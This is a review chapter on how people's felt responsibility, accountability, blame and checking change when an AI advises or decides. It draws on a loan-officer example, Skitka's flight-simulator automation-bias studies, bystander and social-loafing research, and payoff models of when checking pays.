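# Felt responsibility and vigilance when an AI advises and when it decides

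## The roles an AI can have in a decision, and how responsibility and checking are measured

Many decisions that one person used to make alone now also involve an AI system. Banks run models over loan applications, radiologists read scans with software that marks suspicious areas, and programmers review code written by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). In some cases the AI advises and a person decides, while in others the AI decides and a person approves the result, watches, or can stop it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked how this division of labour affects people's sense of responsibility, how closely they check the machine, and who takes the blame after a bad result.

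The research contains three main views. The first is that people who share a decision with a machine feel less responsible and therefore check less. The second is that people check less because of attention and payoffs, regardless of how they feel. The third is that the person operating the machine gets blamed, no matter how little control they had. Writers on all sides use "responsibility" to mean several different things, and much of the evidence comes from alarms, cockpit systems and other automation that predates current AI. This section therefore begins by defining the roles and terms.

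### Four roles, one set of loan files

Suppose a bank's model reads a loan file (application form, payslips, bank statements, credit record) and outputs "grant" or "refuse", with a warning if a document looks forged. Given 100 files, it outputs 50 grants and 50 refusals. Five of each are wrong by the bank's lending rules, and a document in each of those ten files shows why. Marta, a loan officer, is the operator, meaning the person who works with the AI on the decision, whether she makes it, approves it or only monitors it.

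In the advisor role, the AI recommends and a person makes the decision. Suppose Marta decides credit applications. She opens a file, sees the model's recommendation beside the documents, and signs the decision as her own. If she does nothing, the applicant gets no answer.

The bank could also reverse the order and have the AI review Marta's decisions. She reads each file with no model output on the screen and enters her decision. If the model's result differs from hers, a message appears, and she keeps or changes her decision before signing. This is a variant of the advisor role because a person still decides, but the bank now has a record of what she thought before she saw the model's result, which is valuable for measurement.

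Under approval or veto, the AI makes the choice. Under approval, Marta sees a list of 100 finished decisions, each with a one-line reason and a link to the file. She releases them one at a time or all at once, and signs as approver. Under veto, each letter goes out at five o'clock unless she stops it, and she signs the shift log but no individual loans.

When the AI decides alone, the letters go out as soon as the model has run. Marta sees a weekly summary and doesn't sign anything, but she takes the phone calls from people who receive refusal letters.

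In the decider role, the AI's choice takes effect automatically or unless a person stops it. Veto and sole decision clearly fit this definition. Approval is a borderline case, because the AI's choice is already complete when it reaches Marta, but nothing happens until she signs. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, treated approval and veto as nearly the same. They modelled a weapon that either fires only once an operator authorises it or fires unless the operator aborts. The operator has the final say in both versions, so the same formula for the operator's share of the outcome covers both. The versions differ in what happens if the operator does nothing, which may matter a good deal when an officer is tired at the end of the day.

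Engineers have ranked such arrangements since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* set out ten levels of automation for remotely operated underwater vehicles. Below level 5 the choice stays with the person. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time, and from level 7 upward it acts and at most reports afterwards. The scale has no level for an AI that reviews a person's finished decision, because the machine's proposal always comes first. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scheme in 2000 by separating four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. In these terms, Marta's model analyses every file in every role, and the roles differ mainly in who chooses the action and who executes it. Sheridan remarked in 2000, as quoted by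 STS Roundtable, that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names each level after the user's remaining role, and the top two are approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. The approver level covers fewer decisions than approval does in the loan example. If the model sent Marta only the 15 files it rated risky, she would never see its errors among the other 85, however carefully she worked.

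### The role on paper and the role in practice

A job description defines an AI's formal role in a decision, but in practice the role also depends on deadlines, habit, and the effort or risk of disagreeing with the AI.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers who used decision systems in their daily work: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. They found that the systems had three roles. Diagnostic software was an "assistant" because doctors made the final call and overriding the software was an ordinary part of the job. Underwriting systems were "arbiters" that granted or refused loans, and bankers had to explain the result to customers. Scheduling and allocation systems were "managers" because they directed the work.

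Two of the five systems in the manager group only made recommendations, to a recruiting director and a marketing manager. Formally, these systems were advisors, but Lee and colleagues classed them as managers because the organisation expected staff to follow the output and justify any departure from it. The recruiting director said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." Suppose Marta's bank requires a written reason and a supervisor's countersignature whenever she departs from the model, but only one click when she agrees. Her contract still names her as the decision-maker, but her role is closer to holding a veto that takes extra work to use.

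A system can also have less authority in practice than on paper. A crew member at a chain told the interviewers that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after an inspector complained, then went back to doing what they wanted.

Sixteen interviews can show that such arrangements exist, but not how common they are. Each role also came almost entirely from one industry, so the study cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of the industry, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The classification rule is still useful for interpreting experiments. An experimenter may tell participants that "the AI only advises", but the pay scheme or the time limit may give it a different role in practice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang raise a similar concern about approvers, listing how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open design question.

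### Four things that "responsibility" can mean

Felt responsibility is how far operators regard the outcome as their own doing and duty. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone else. Wilkins (2019), in the master's thesis *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is a preparedness to account. Causal responsibility is the share of an outcome that the person's contribution determined. Blame is the fault that others assign to a person, firm or machine after a bad outcome.

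Causal share, accountability, blame and felt responsibility can easily differ. Suppose Marta, as approver, releases all 100 decisions with one click and a borrower on one of the bad loans defaults. She has no causal share in the batch because she changed none of the model's choices. She may still be blamed heavily because her signature is on the loan, even if she feels that the model did it. Suppose instead that the model decides alone and Marta answers the telephone. She again has no causal share, but her accountability to customers is high. One banker told Lee and colleagues that customers asked her, not the system, why it had turned them down. When the model only advises, an unaudited officer who reads thirty files closely and overrules it on all of them has a large causal share and almost no accountability. Marta may also feel responsible for a refusal that the model issued without her,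 even if she has little responsibility of any other kind.

Published definitions do not always follow these distinctions. Lee and colleagues define accountability as who must "justify, explain, or absorb the consequences" of a decision, which includes part of blame. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to an operator, and warn that an operator can carry full legal responsibility for an outcome while contributing very little to it.

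### Measuring felt responsibility and accountability

Researchers measure felt responsibility mostly with rating scales. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students played quality inspectors who accepted or rejected items with the help of a red or green indicator. Afterwards they rated statements from 1 to 7. One statement was that they had relied more on the system's indications than on their own detection abilities, and another was that a human aided by this system "remains responsible for the classification process". The statements about the participant's own part all concern contribution, meaning whether people see the outcome as their doing. None of them measure whether people see it as their duty, so two studies of "felt responsibility" may have measured different parts of it.

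A scale can also miss an effect that shows in behaviour. Wilkins had 40 students run a simulated hospital alongside a computer agent. Half expected an interview in which they would have to justify their strategies; the other half believed that a broken hard drive meant nobody was collecting data. The students who expected an interview shared more staff with the agent, 13.9 units on average against 9.25. But when Wilkins asked both groups how prepared they were to justify their decisions, those expecting an interview averaged 5.55 out of 7 and the others 5.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The question may have measured confidence instead of accountability, since students who expected no interview could easily feel ready for one.

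### Measuring causal responsibility

Douer and Meyer compute the human share of a yes-or-no decision from how well the machine's output predicts the person's choice:

$$\text{Resp} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

Here $X$ is the person's choice and $Y$ is the machine's output. $H(X)$ is entropy, a measure in bits of how unpredictable the choices are, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the unpredictability that remains once the machine's output is known. The ratio is 0 if the output fully determines the choice and 1 if the choice is independent of it.

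If Marta, in the advisor role, catches all ten of the model's errors and otherwise follows it, she grants 50 loans and refuses 50, so $H(X)$ is 1 bit. She departs from the model on one file in ten in each half, so $H(X \mid Y)$ is about 0.47 bits and her share is 47 per cent. Her share falls to about 14 per cent if she catches only one error in each half, and to zero if she follows the model throughout.

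Causal responsibility can't replace a measure of checking, because the formula doesn't account for why the officer departs from the model or agrees with it. An officer who reverses five grants and five refusals at random also scores 47 per cent. An officer who checks every file of a faultless model, and rightly agrees each time, scores zero, the same as one who signs without reading.

Nor is a larger share always better, as the 2019 experiment found. Each student judged whether rectangles came from a "long" or a "short" group, and the experimenters made this easy or hard by changing how far the groups overlapped. Douer and Meyer then compared the share that an ideal user would take with the share that participants took:

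| Person's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Ideal human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The large gap is in the second row. People who were poor at the task kept nearly half of the decision and did worse than they would have by following the indicator. The indicator was a coloured square like those in older alarm systems, with no explanations or conversation.

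The formula describes an average over many cases. For a single outcome, Douer and Meyer cite a different measure, $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the person's action decisive. If Marta approved the loan that failed, her refusal alone would have stopped it, so $N$ is 0 and her responsibility is 1. If two officers had signed and either signature would have been enough, $N$ is 1 and each officer's responsibility is 1/2. It is therefore correct to give an approver who never departs from the model a responsibility of 0 over the batch and 1 for the loan that failed.

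### Measuring checking

Checking, which many experiments call verification, means comparing the AI's output with independent evidence before accepting it. The most direct way to measure it is to hide the evidence behind buttons and log which ones the participant clicks. If Marta accepts a "grant" without opening the payslips, she has not checked the income. But she could open a payslip without reading it, and the buttons make checking more work than it would be with the papers on the desk.

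The time a person spends on each file is easier to record but harder to interpret. If Marta's average falls from forty seconds a file to eight, she may have stopped checking, or she may have learned where to look.

Planted machine errors test whether checking works. The experimenter makes some outputs wrong, leaves the contrary evidence within reach, and counts how many errors get through. These fall into two kinds:

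- An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The model gives no warning about a forged payslip, Marta does not look at it, and the loan goes out.
- A commission error is following a wrong machine recommendation although contrary evidence was available. The model says "refuse" because of an old default, a letter in the file shows that the default belongs to someone else of the same name, and Marta refuses.

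Both can come from automation bias, the use of a machine's output in place of one's own search for information, but one can increase without the other. Douer and Meyer note that responding to an alarm and relying on its silence are partly independent habits, affected by different factors. Experimenters who plant errors must also decide how many to plant. Ten wrong outputs in 100 give them errors to count but also make participants more wary, and a system in use may go wrong far less often.

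Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, so researchers have to know which advice was correct to measure either. Even then, they cannot infer reliance from cases where the person's first decision already matched the AI's advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out.

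The reviewing arrangement helps here. Suppose Marta's first decisions differ from the model's on 20 of the 100 files, and the model is right on 12 of those and she is right on 8. If she changes her mind on 9 of the 12, her relative AI-reliance is 0.75. If she keeps her decision on 4 of the 8, her relative self-reliance is 0.5. The other 80 files don't count toward either figure. The method's drawback is that it requires her to form a view before seeing the model's decision, whereas an officer in the ordinary advisor role may never form one.

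### Measuring blame

To measure blame, researchers describe a bad outcome to people who had no part in it and ask them to rate each party's fault separately or to divide the fault among the parties, for example 50 per cent to Marta, 30 to the bank and 20 to the model's developer. Tort law, the law of compensation for harm, divides fault in a similar way under the doctrine of comparative responsibility, which Douer and Meyer liken to the sharing of responsibility between a person and an automated system. When the shares must add up to 100 per cent, adding the AI itself to the list of parties will probably reduce Marta's share, even if nobody thinks any better of what she did. Separate ratings avoid this because everyone's fault can rise at once, but raters then don't have to choose who should bear the loss.

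## The view that sharing a decision with a machine weakens responsibility and so weakens checking

The first view draws on diffusion of responsibility, the idea from social psychology that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it. Psychologists first used it to explain why witnesses to an emergency may do nothing. In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, applied the idea to cockpit computers. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on that research, Skitka concluded that people hand the main responsibility for monitoring to an automated aid and then routinely miss whatever the aid fails to detect.

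### Bystanders and social loafing

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put each New York University student alone in a small room to discuss the strains of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker said he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Each microphone worked only during its owner's turn, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

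| Other bystanders the student believed were listening | Reported before the victim's voice cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one bystander had reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula, $1-(1-P)^n$, where $P$ is the chance that one person helps and $n$ is the number of people present. By the time the voice cut off, four extra bystanders had made the victim no safer. Early in the seizure they made him less safe. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander had helped about half the time, but nobody in a group of five would have helped.

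Darley and Latané gave three reasons why a person might not help when others are present. The duty to help is shared by everyone present, the blame for not helping is shared too, and anyone who can't see the others may assume that somebody is already helping. The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent, since many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

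However, Darley and Latané inferred felt responsibility from how quickly people acted and did not measure it directly. When asked, students in the larger groups said that they had been aware of the others but that this had not affected what they did. People may be unable to report this kind of influence on themselves, or the cause may have been something else. Students also did not hold back more when the other bystander seemed better qualified. All five who heard that person claim to be a premedical student with emergency-ward experience reported the seizure. Five people is a very small sample, but the result does not fit the expectation that people hand over more responsibility to a more competent machine.

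Monitoring a machine takes effort for hours, unlike reporting a seizure, which is a single act. Research on social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone, is therefore a closer match. Skitka's report cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of 75 per cent as many uses for a common object as people working alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when trying to spot brief flashes on a screen, a task much like watching an instrument panel.

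In 1993 Karau and Williams pooled 78 studies of social loafing and found it across many kinds of task. People loafed more when nobody could evaluate their individual contribution, when the task meant little to them, when they expected their co-workers to do well, and when their work duplicated someone else's. They loafed less, or not at all, when others could identify their work or when they expected a partner to do badly. Karau and Williams's explanation was that people try hard in a group only as far as they expect their effort to affect a result they care about. This explanation doesn't require a change in felt responsibility, because an operator could feel fully responsible for the outcome and still conclude that checking the gauges again wouldn't affect it.

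### From a shared task to a missed error

Applied to a machine, the argument has four steps:

1. The operator comes to treat the machine as a member of the team with its own part of the job.
2. Because the job now seems shared, the operator's felt responsibility falls.
3. The operator makes less effort, which in practice means looking at fewer gauges or opening fewer documents.
4. Errors that a look would have caught get through.

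On this account, Marta misses the forged payslip because she has come to think of forgery as the model's job.

The argument predicts less checking as the AI moves from advisor to decider. When the AI advises, nothing happens until Marta decides, so she is much like the lone bystander. Under approval, she receives a finished decision, and her reading of the file duplicates the model's work. Under veto, a careful officer who finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who never looked. Karau and Williams found the most loafing under these conditions. The bystander's excuse that somebody else is probably acting also becomes true, because the machine has already acted.

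The prediction depends on felt responsibility following the AI's formal role, and it may not. Marta might feel more responsible when she has to sign for 100 decisions she didn't make. Having a veto could also make her anxious, since she would be the last person able to stop a bad loan.

It is also uncertain whether people treat machines as teammates. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, a 2021 study, found that people who tend to loaf in general also reported less effort when they worked with a virtual assistant. This could mean that loafing carries over from human partners to software, or only that these people put little effort into most things. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with a generative AI agent under three interface layouts. The participants with stronger preferences reported less loafing in the "Roundtable" layout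 than in the "Peripheral" or "Breakout" layouts, while their partners reported no significant difference. The overall effect is borderline because the published p-value is 0.046, but the published test statistic corresponds to about 0.056.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) tests the hypothesis that people take more of the responsibility for a bad outcome when their partner is an AI system than when it is a human colleague. Participants imagined assessing and approving loan applications with one or the other, then used a slider to divide responsibility between themselves and their partner. The hypothesis is consistent with the argument from diffusion, despite seeming to contradict it, because that argument concerns people who would otherwise work alone. An operator could easily feel more responsible beside an AI than beside a colleague, and still feel less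 responsible than with no partner.

### The flight simulator experiment

The main evidence for this view comes from older automation. In the NASA report's first study, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and respond whenever any gauge went into the red.

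Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The other students flew with the same events but no aid.

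| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row matters most because it shows that the students without the aid almost never missed these events. If boredom alone caused the misses, both groups should have missed them about equally often, so something about having the aid caused the lapses. The figures for wrong directives have no comparison group, because only people with an aid can follow its bad advice. Still, only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

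Skitka's discussion of these results gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unflagged events as 65 per cent, but their average of 2.44 misses out of six means an accuracy of 59 per cent. The average is almost certainly the correct figure, because the 3.56 correct responses it implies, added to 83.03 on the ordinary events and 2.08 on those with wrong directives, give exactly the overall score of 88.67. The 65 per cent may have been copied by mistake from the share of wrong directives that students followed, which was also 65 per cent.

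The students underrated the aid. On average they thought it caught about 81 per cent of events, when it caught 94 per cent. Yet they relied on it heavily, even with accurate gauges on the same screen. This is probably the best point in favour of the diffusion view, because if they had relied on the aid simply from excessive trust, one would expect them to have overrated it.

The aid also helped overall. Students with it gave about five more correct responses per 100 events, because they gained eleven on the ordinary events and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. The published version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), reports in its abstract that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presented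 the same side of the result to its industry readers. Whether the aid is worth having depends on how often it fails and how serious each kind of miss is. In a real cockpit, one missed engine warning could outweigh many prompt button presses.

The aid only advised and never pressed a button itself. The experiment therefore compares an advising machine with no machine, and it can't show what happens to checking when a machine moves from advising to deciding. People who hold the diffusion view often extend the result to that case anyway.

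### Did the students hand over responsibility?

After the flights, the students with the aid rated statements from 1 to 7. Two of the statements concerned responsibility, one of them being "The AMA allowed me to off-load responsibility for gauge events" (AMA was the aid's name). Skitka then correlated the answers of 39 students with their errors. The scanned copy in NASA's archive has lost one row of these correlations, apparently the row for how difficult the task seemed. Matching the remaining numbers to their labels in order gives the following:

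| What students reported afterwards | Correlation with omission errors | Correlation with commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Effort they had made | .22 | .05 |
| Belief that the aid made them more accurate | .44 | .59 |
| Off-loading responsibility to the aid | .44 | .66 |
| Estimated share of events the aid missed | −.32 | −.28 |
| Estimated share of wrong directives | −.35 | −.44 |

Students who agreed that they had off-loaded responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The correlation was .66, which is high for a questionnaire, but with 39 people the true value could plausibly lie between about .43 and .81.

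But the students answered after the task, so the direction of cause is unclear. Someone who had spent an hour following the aid might agree that it had let them off-load responsibility because that described what they had done. Students might also have been making excuses for their errors, though this is less likely, as the report mentions performance feedback only for the practice trials and many students may not have known how many errors they had made. The phrase "off-load responsibility for gauge events" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the student felt less of a duty to watch the gauges, or that the student let the aid watch them. If students read it the second way, the correlation shows only that people who relied on the aid made the errors that come from relying on it.

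Belief that the aid improved accuracy predicted errors almost as well as off-loading did (.59 against .66), and with so few students the difference isn't meaningful. A student who found the aid helpful would probably agree with both sets of statements, but the report includes no test of whether off-loading still predicts errors among students who found the aid equally useful.

The bottom two rows favour a different explanation, that people watch a machine more closely when they distrust it. Students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. Skitka's summary mistakenly reports the opposite, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.

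The experiment gives no direct support for two steps of the argument. The students without an aid could not answer questions about off-loading responsibility to it, so the experiment can't show that the aid lowered felt responsibility. The two groups also reported making equal effort. But the effort questions covered whether students had tried to track better and respond faster, not how often they had looked at the gauges, so checking could have dropped without changing their answers.

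A better test would change how responsible people feel and measure whether their checking changes too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers came close to this in 1998 with pilots in airline-style cockpits. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more, but the experimenters' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

### Not looking, or looking and disbelieving

The argument also depends on the assumption that people follow wrong directives because they haven't checked. They might instead check the gauges but trust the computer more. Skitka tested this by giving 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

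On average the students favoured neither source and mostly went with whichever was more reliable. People who have contrary evidence in front of them don't seem to dismiss it because it conflicts with a computer. Skitka concluded that participants in the simulator had not looked at the contrary evidence. That fits the diffusion view, but it fits any other explanation of reduced checking equally well. Students working on paper also have far more time to compare two numbers than students in the middle of a simulated flight.

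In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power station, students leaned towards acting if one source recommended it and the other recommended doing nothing, at least when acting carried little personal risk or doing nothing might be dangerous. The wrong directives in the simulator were generally to press something when the gauges indicated no response or a different one. Some of the 3.92 commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting and have little to do with the machine.

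### Adding a second crew member

If sharing a task weakens responsibility, it matters whether a second person helps. In the second study in the NASA report, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, all with the aid. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

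Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that crews and solo pilots made about the same number of errors. Across all conditions, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each.

An average of 1.85 misses out of six unflagged events is a miss rate of about 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, so a crew would miss about 0.6 events out of six. The second person seems to have added almost none of this expected benefit. Similarly, in the bystander experiment, a victim with five potential helpers had no better chance of being helped than a victim with one.

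Diffusion of responsibility could explain this, but so could the arithmetic problems. A co-pilot who is multiplying two-digit numbers may not see a gauge that stays red for ten seconds, however responsible they feel. The two students also watched the same screen and received the same messages from the aid, so they were likely to miss the same events, which would make the calculation above too optimistic. Because no crew flew without the aid, the study can't separate handing responsibility to the machine from handing it to the other person.

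The training conditions are more of a problem for the diffusion view. Some students were told only that they could verify the aid's directives, while others were told that they must. Half of each group also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. Neither the stricter instruction nor the prompt reduced errors, although both come close to telling operators that checking is their job. Explaining how people over-rely on automation reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors. The report did not measure how responsible students felt, so the instruction to verify may not have changed this. But if weakened responsibility were the main cause of the errors, the instruction would probably have reduced them somewhat.

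*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested the effect of a human partner more directly. Participants monitored and cross-checked an automated system, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. Partners who believed that the experimenters would evaluate only the team made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25 per cent fewer of the automation's failures. As a result, two partners together did no better than one person. Partners who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams did better than a single person.

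This is good evidence that people loaf when they monitor a machine together, and that they stop when someone will look at their individual results, as Karau and Williams would predict. But the participants were leaving the work to another human. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) examined whether people loaf in the same way when the partner is a machine, using a robot that inspected circuit boards before a person did.

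Even Skitka and her colleagues did not explain automation bias by responsibility alone. The abstract of their crew study, *Automation bias and errors*, links the bias to a general human tendency to take "the road of least cognitive effort". An operator could save effort in this way while feeling as responsible as before.

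## The view that checking falls because of attention and payoff, whatever people feel

The second view explains low checking without appealing to any change in felt responsibility. Some of its supporters argue that people check less because they have to divide their attention among several tasks. Others stress payoff, since checking a machine that is nearly always right takes effort and rarely finds an error.

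### Attention

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency is the human-factors term for monitoring or cross-checking a machine too little. Until then, researchers had mostly studied it separately from automation bias.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when an operator has manual tasks that compete with the automated one. In Skitka's flight simulator, a manual tracking task competed with watching the gauges. A student who looked away from the tracking task risked doing worse at it immediately, while a glance at the gauges usually showed nothing that the aid had not already announced. The student could therefore stop watching the gauges without thinking about whose duty it was to watch them. Parasuraman and Manzey also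 found complacency in both experts and novices, and found that simple practice did not remove it.

Competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even among people with only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram with a computer's help. Reading the trace takes effort even when there is nothing else to do, and the computer's answer may make that effort seem unnecessary. This explanation depends more on whether checking seems worth the effort than on divided attention.

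### Why a missed failure doesn't prove complacency

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected to the way researchers identified complacency. Typically an automated system failed, the operator didn't notice, and the experimenter concluded that the operator had been complacent. They complained that this blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

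The argument starts from the fact that people can't look at everything at once. Suppose a gauge turns red for ten seconds when something fails, and an operator with many other instruments does best overall by glancing at it every forty seconds. The operator will catch only about one failure in four, even with the best possible division of attention. Glancing every ten seconds would catch every failure, but the operator would have to neglect the other instruments.

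Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to work out an optimal rate of checking before judging whether an operator is complacent. This rate depends on how often each instrument is likely to show a problem and how serious a miss would be. An operator is complacent only if he or she checks less often than that. By this standard, rarely checking a very reliable machine can be optimal, even if the operator misses the one failure that occurs.

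Accident investigators face the same difficulty. Aerossurance reports that when Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75 per cent. These workers were avoiding trains rather than monitoring a machine, and the figure covers only occasions when something went wrong. To judge whether they were too relaxed, we would also need to know how often they behaved the same way without incident, and what extra precautions would have required.

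An optimal rate of monitoring is hard to work out. Bagheri and Jamieson tried to do so in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004). They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty, so their behaviour was not simply rational. But they became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the idea that they had grown complacent.

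In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was, which complicates the payoff argument. Whether people should check a reliable machine less often depends on the payoffs and probabilities used in the calculation, and researchers can reasonably disagree about those.

### A simple rule for when checking pays

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose Marta approves the model's loan decisions and is considering whether to open the documents behind one of them. Checking pays, from her point of view, when

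$$q \times d \times s \times L > c$$

where:

- $q$ is the AI's error rate
- $d$ is the chance that a check catches an error
- $s$ is the share of the loss that she feels as her own, from 0 to 1
- $L$ is the loss from an uncaught error
- $c$ is the cost of checking, including her time and effort

Let $q$ be 0.02, $d$ 0.8, $L$ 1,000 and $c$ 4. A check then prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16. Marta feels only $s$ × 16 of this as her own, so checking is worthwhile for her only if $s$ is above 0.25. If the bank improves the model until $q$ is 0.004, a check prevents an expected loss of 3.2. That is less than the cost of 4, so checking isn't worthwhile even for an officer who feels the whole loss as their own ($s$ = 1).

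| AI's error rate | Expected loss that one check prevents | Share of the loss Marta must feel for checking to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | More than 0.05 |
| 2% | 16 | More than 0.25 |
| 1% | 8 | More than 0.50 |
| 0.4% | 3.2 | Checking doesn't pay even at 1 |

Felt responsibility affects whether people check only when the model's error rate is in a middle range. When the model is wrong one time in ten, almost anyone would check. When it is wrong less than one time in 200, even people who feel responsible won't keep checking, because the effort outweighs the benefit. Between these rates, an officer will check only if they feel responsible.

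How reliable a model must be before checking stops being worthwhile depends on the stakes. If an uncaught error cost 100,000, as it easily could in a cockpit or a hospital, checking a model with an error rate of 0.4 per cent would be worthwhile for anyone who felt more than about 1 per cent of the loss. The cost of checking also changes during the day. If a queue builds up and each check delays other urgent work, the cost, $c$, might rise from 4 to 20, and checking the model with a 2 per cent error rate would stop being worthwhile at any level of responsibility. The attention and payoff explanations overlap here, because competing tasks raise the cost of each check.

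The rule also assumes that Marta knows the error rate, but in practice she has to estimate it. If she carefully checks 50 decisions from the model with a 2 per cent error rate, she has about a 45 per cent chance of finding no errors. She might then reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, and once she stops, she won't see the errors that would change her mind. An occasional check can therefore be useful even when it isn't worth the effort for that file alone, because she also learns about the machine.

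Some evidence from more recent AI suggests that people adjust their effort in this way. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) found that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, as the rule implies if they take confidence as a sign that an error is unlikely. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement, so they weren't simply deferring to it. The best policy in the study was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction.

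### What people opened before following a wrong diagnosis

Moray and Inagaki's standard requires a record of what people looked at, compared with what they needed to look at. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, made such a record using a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The diagnostic aid was older automation. When a fault occurred, it raised an alarm, named the cause and recommended a repair, which the operator then carried out. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs appeared for ten seconds when the operator clicked on them, so the experimenters could count how many each person had opened of those needed to confirm a diagnosis.

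The participants were 24 engineering students, one of whom was excluded. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the 100-minute test, it handled eleven faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Met missed faults in training | Only heard that failures could occur |
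|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault, while all seemed well | 19.06 | 14.43 |
| Failed to notice the first fault that the aid missed | 18.2% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second fault that the aid missed | 18.2% | 22.2% |

Warning the students helped much less than letting them see the aid fail. Those who were only warned caught up after one real failure in the test. Each percentage is based on only about ten people, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference on the first fault the aid missed is too large to put down to chance.

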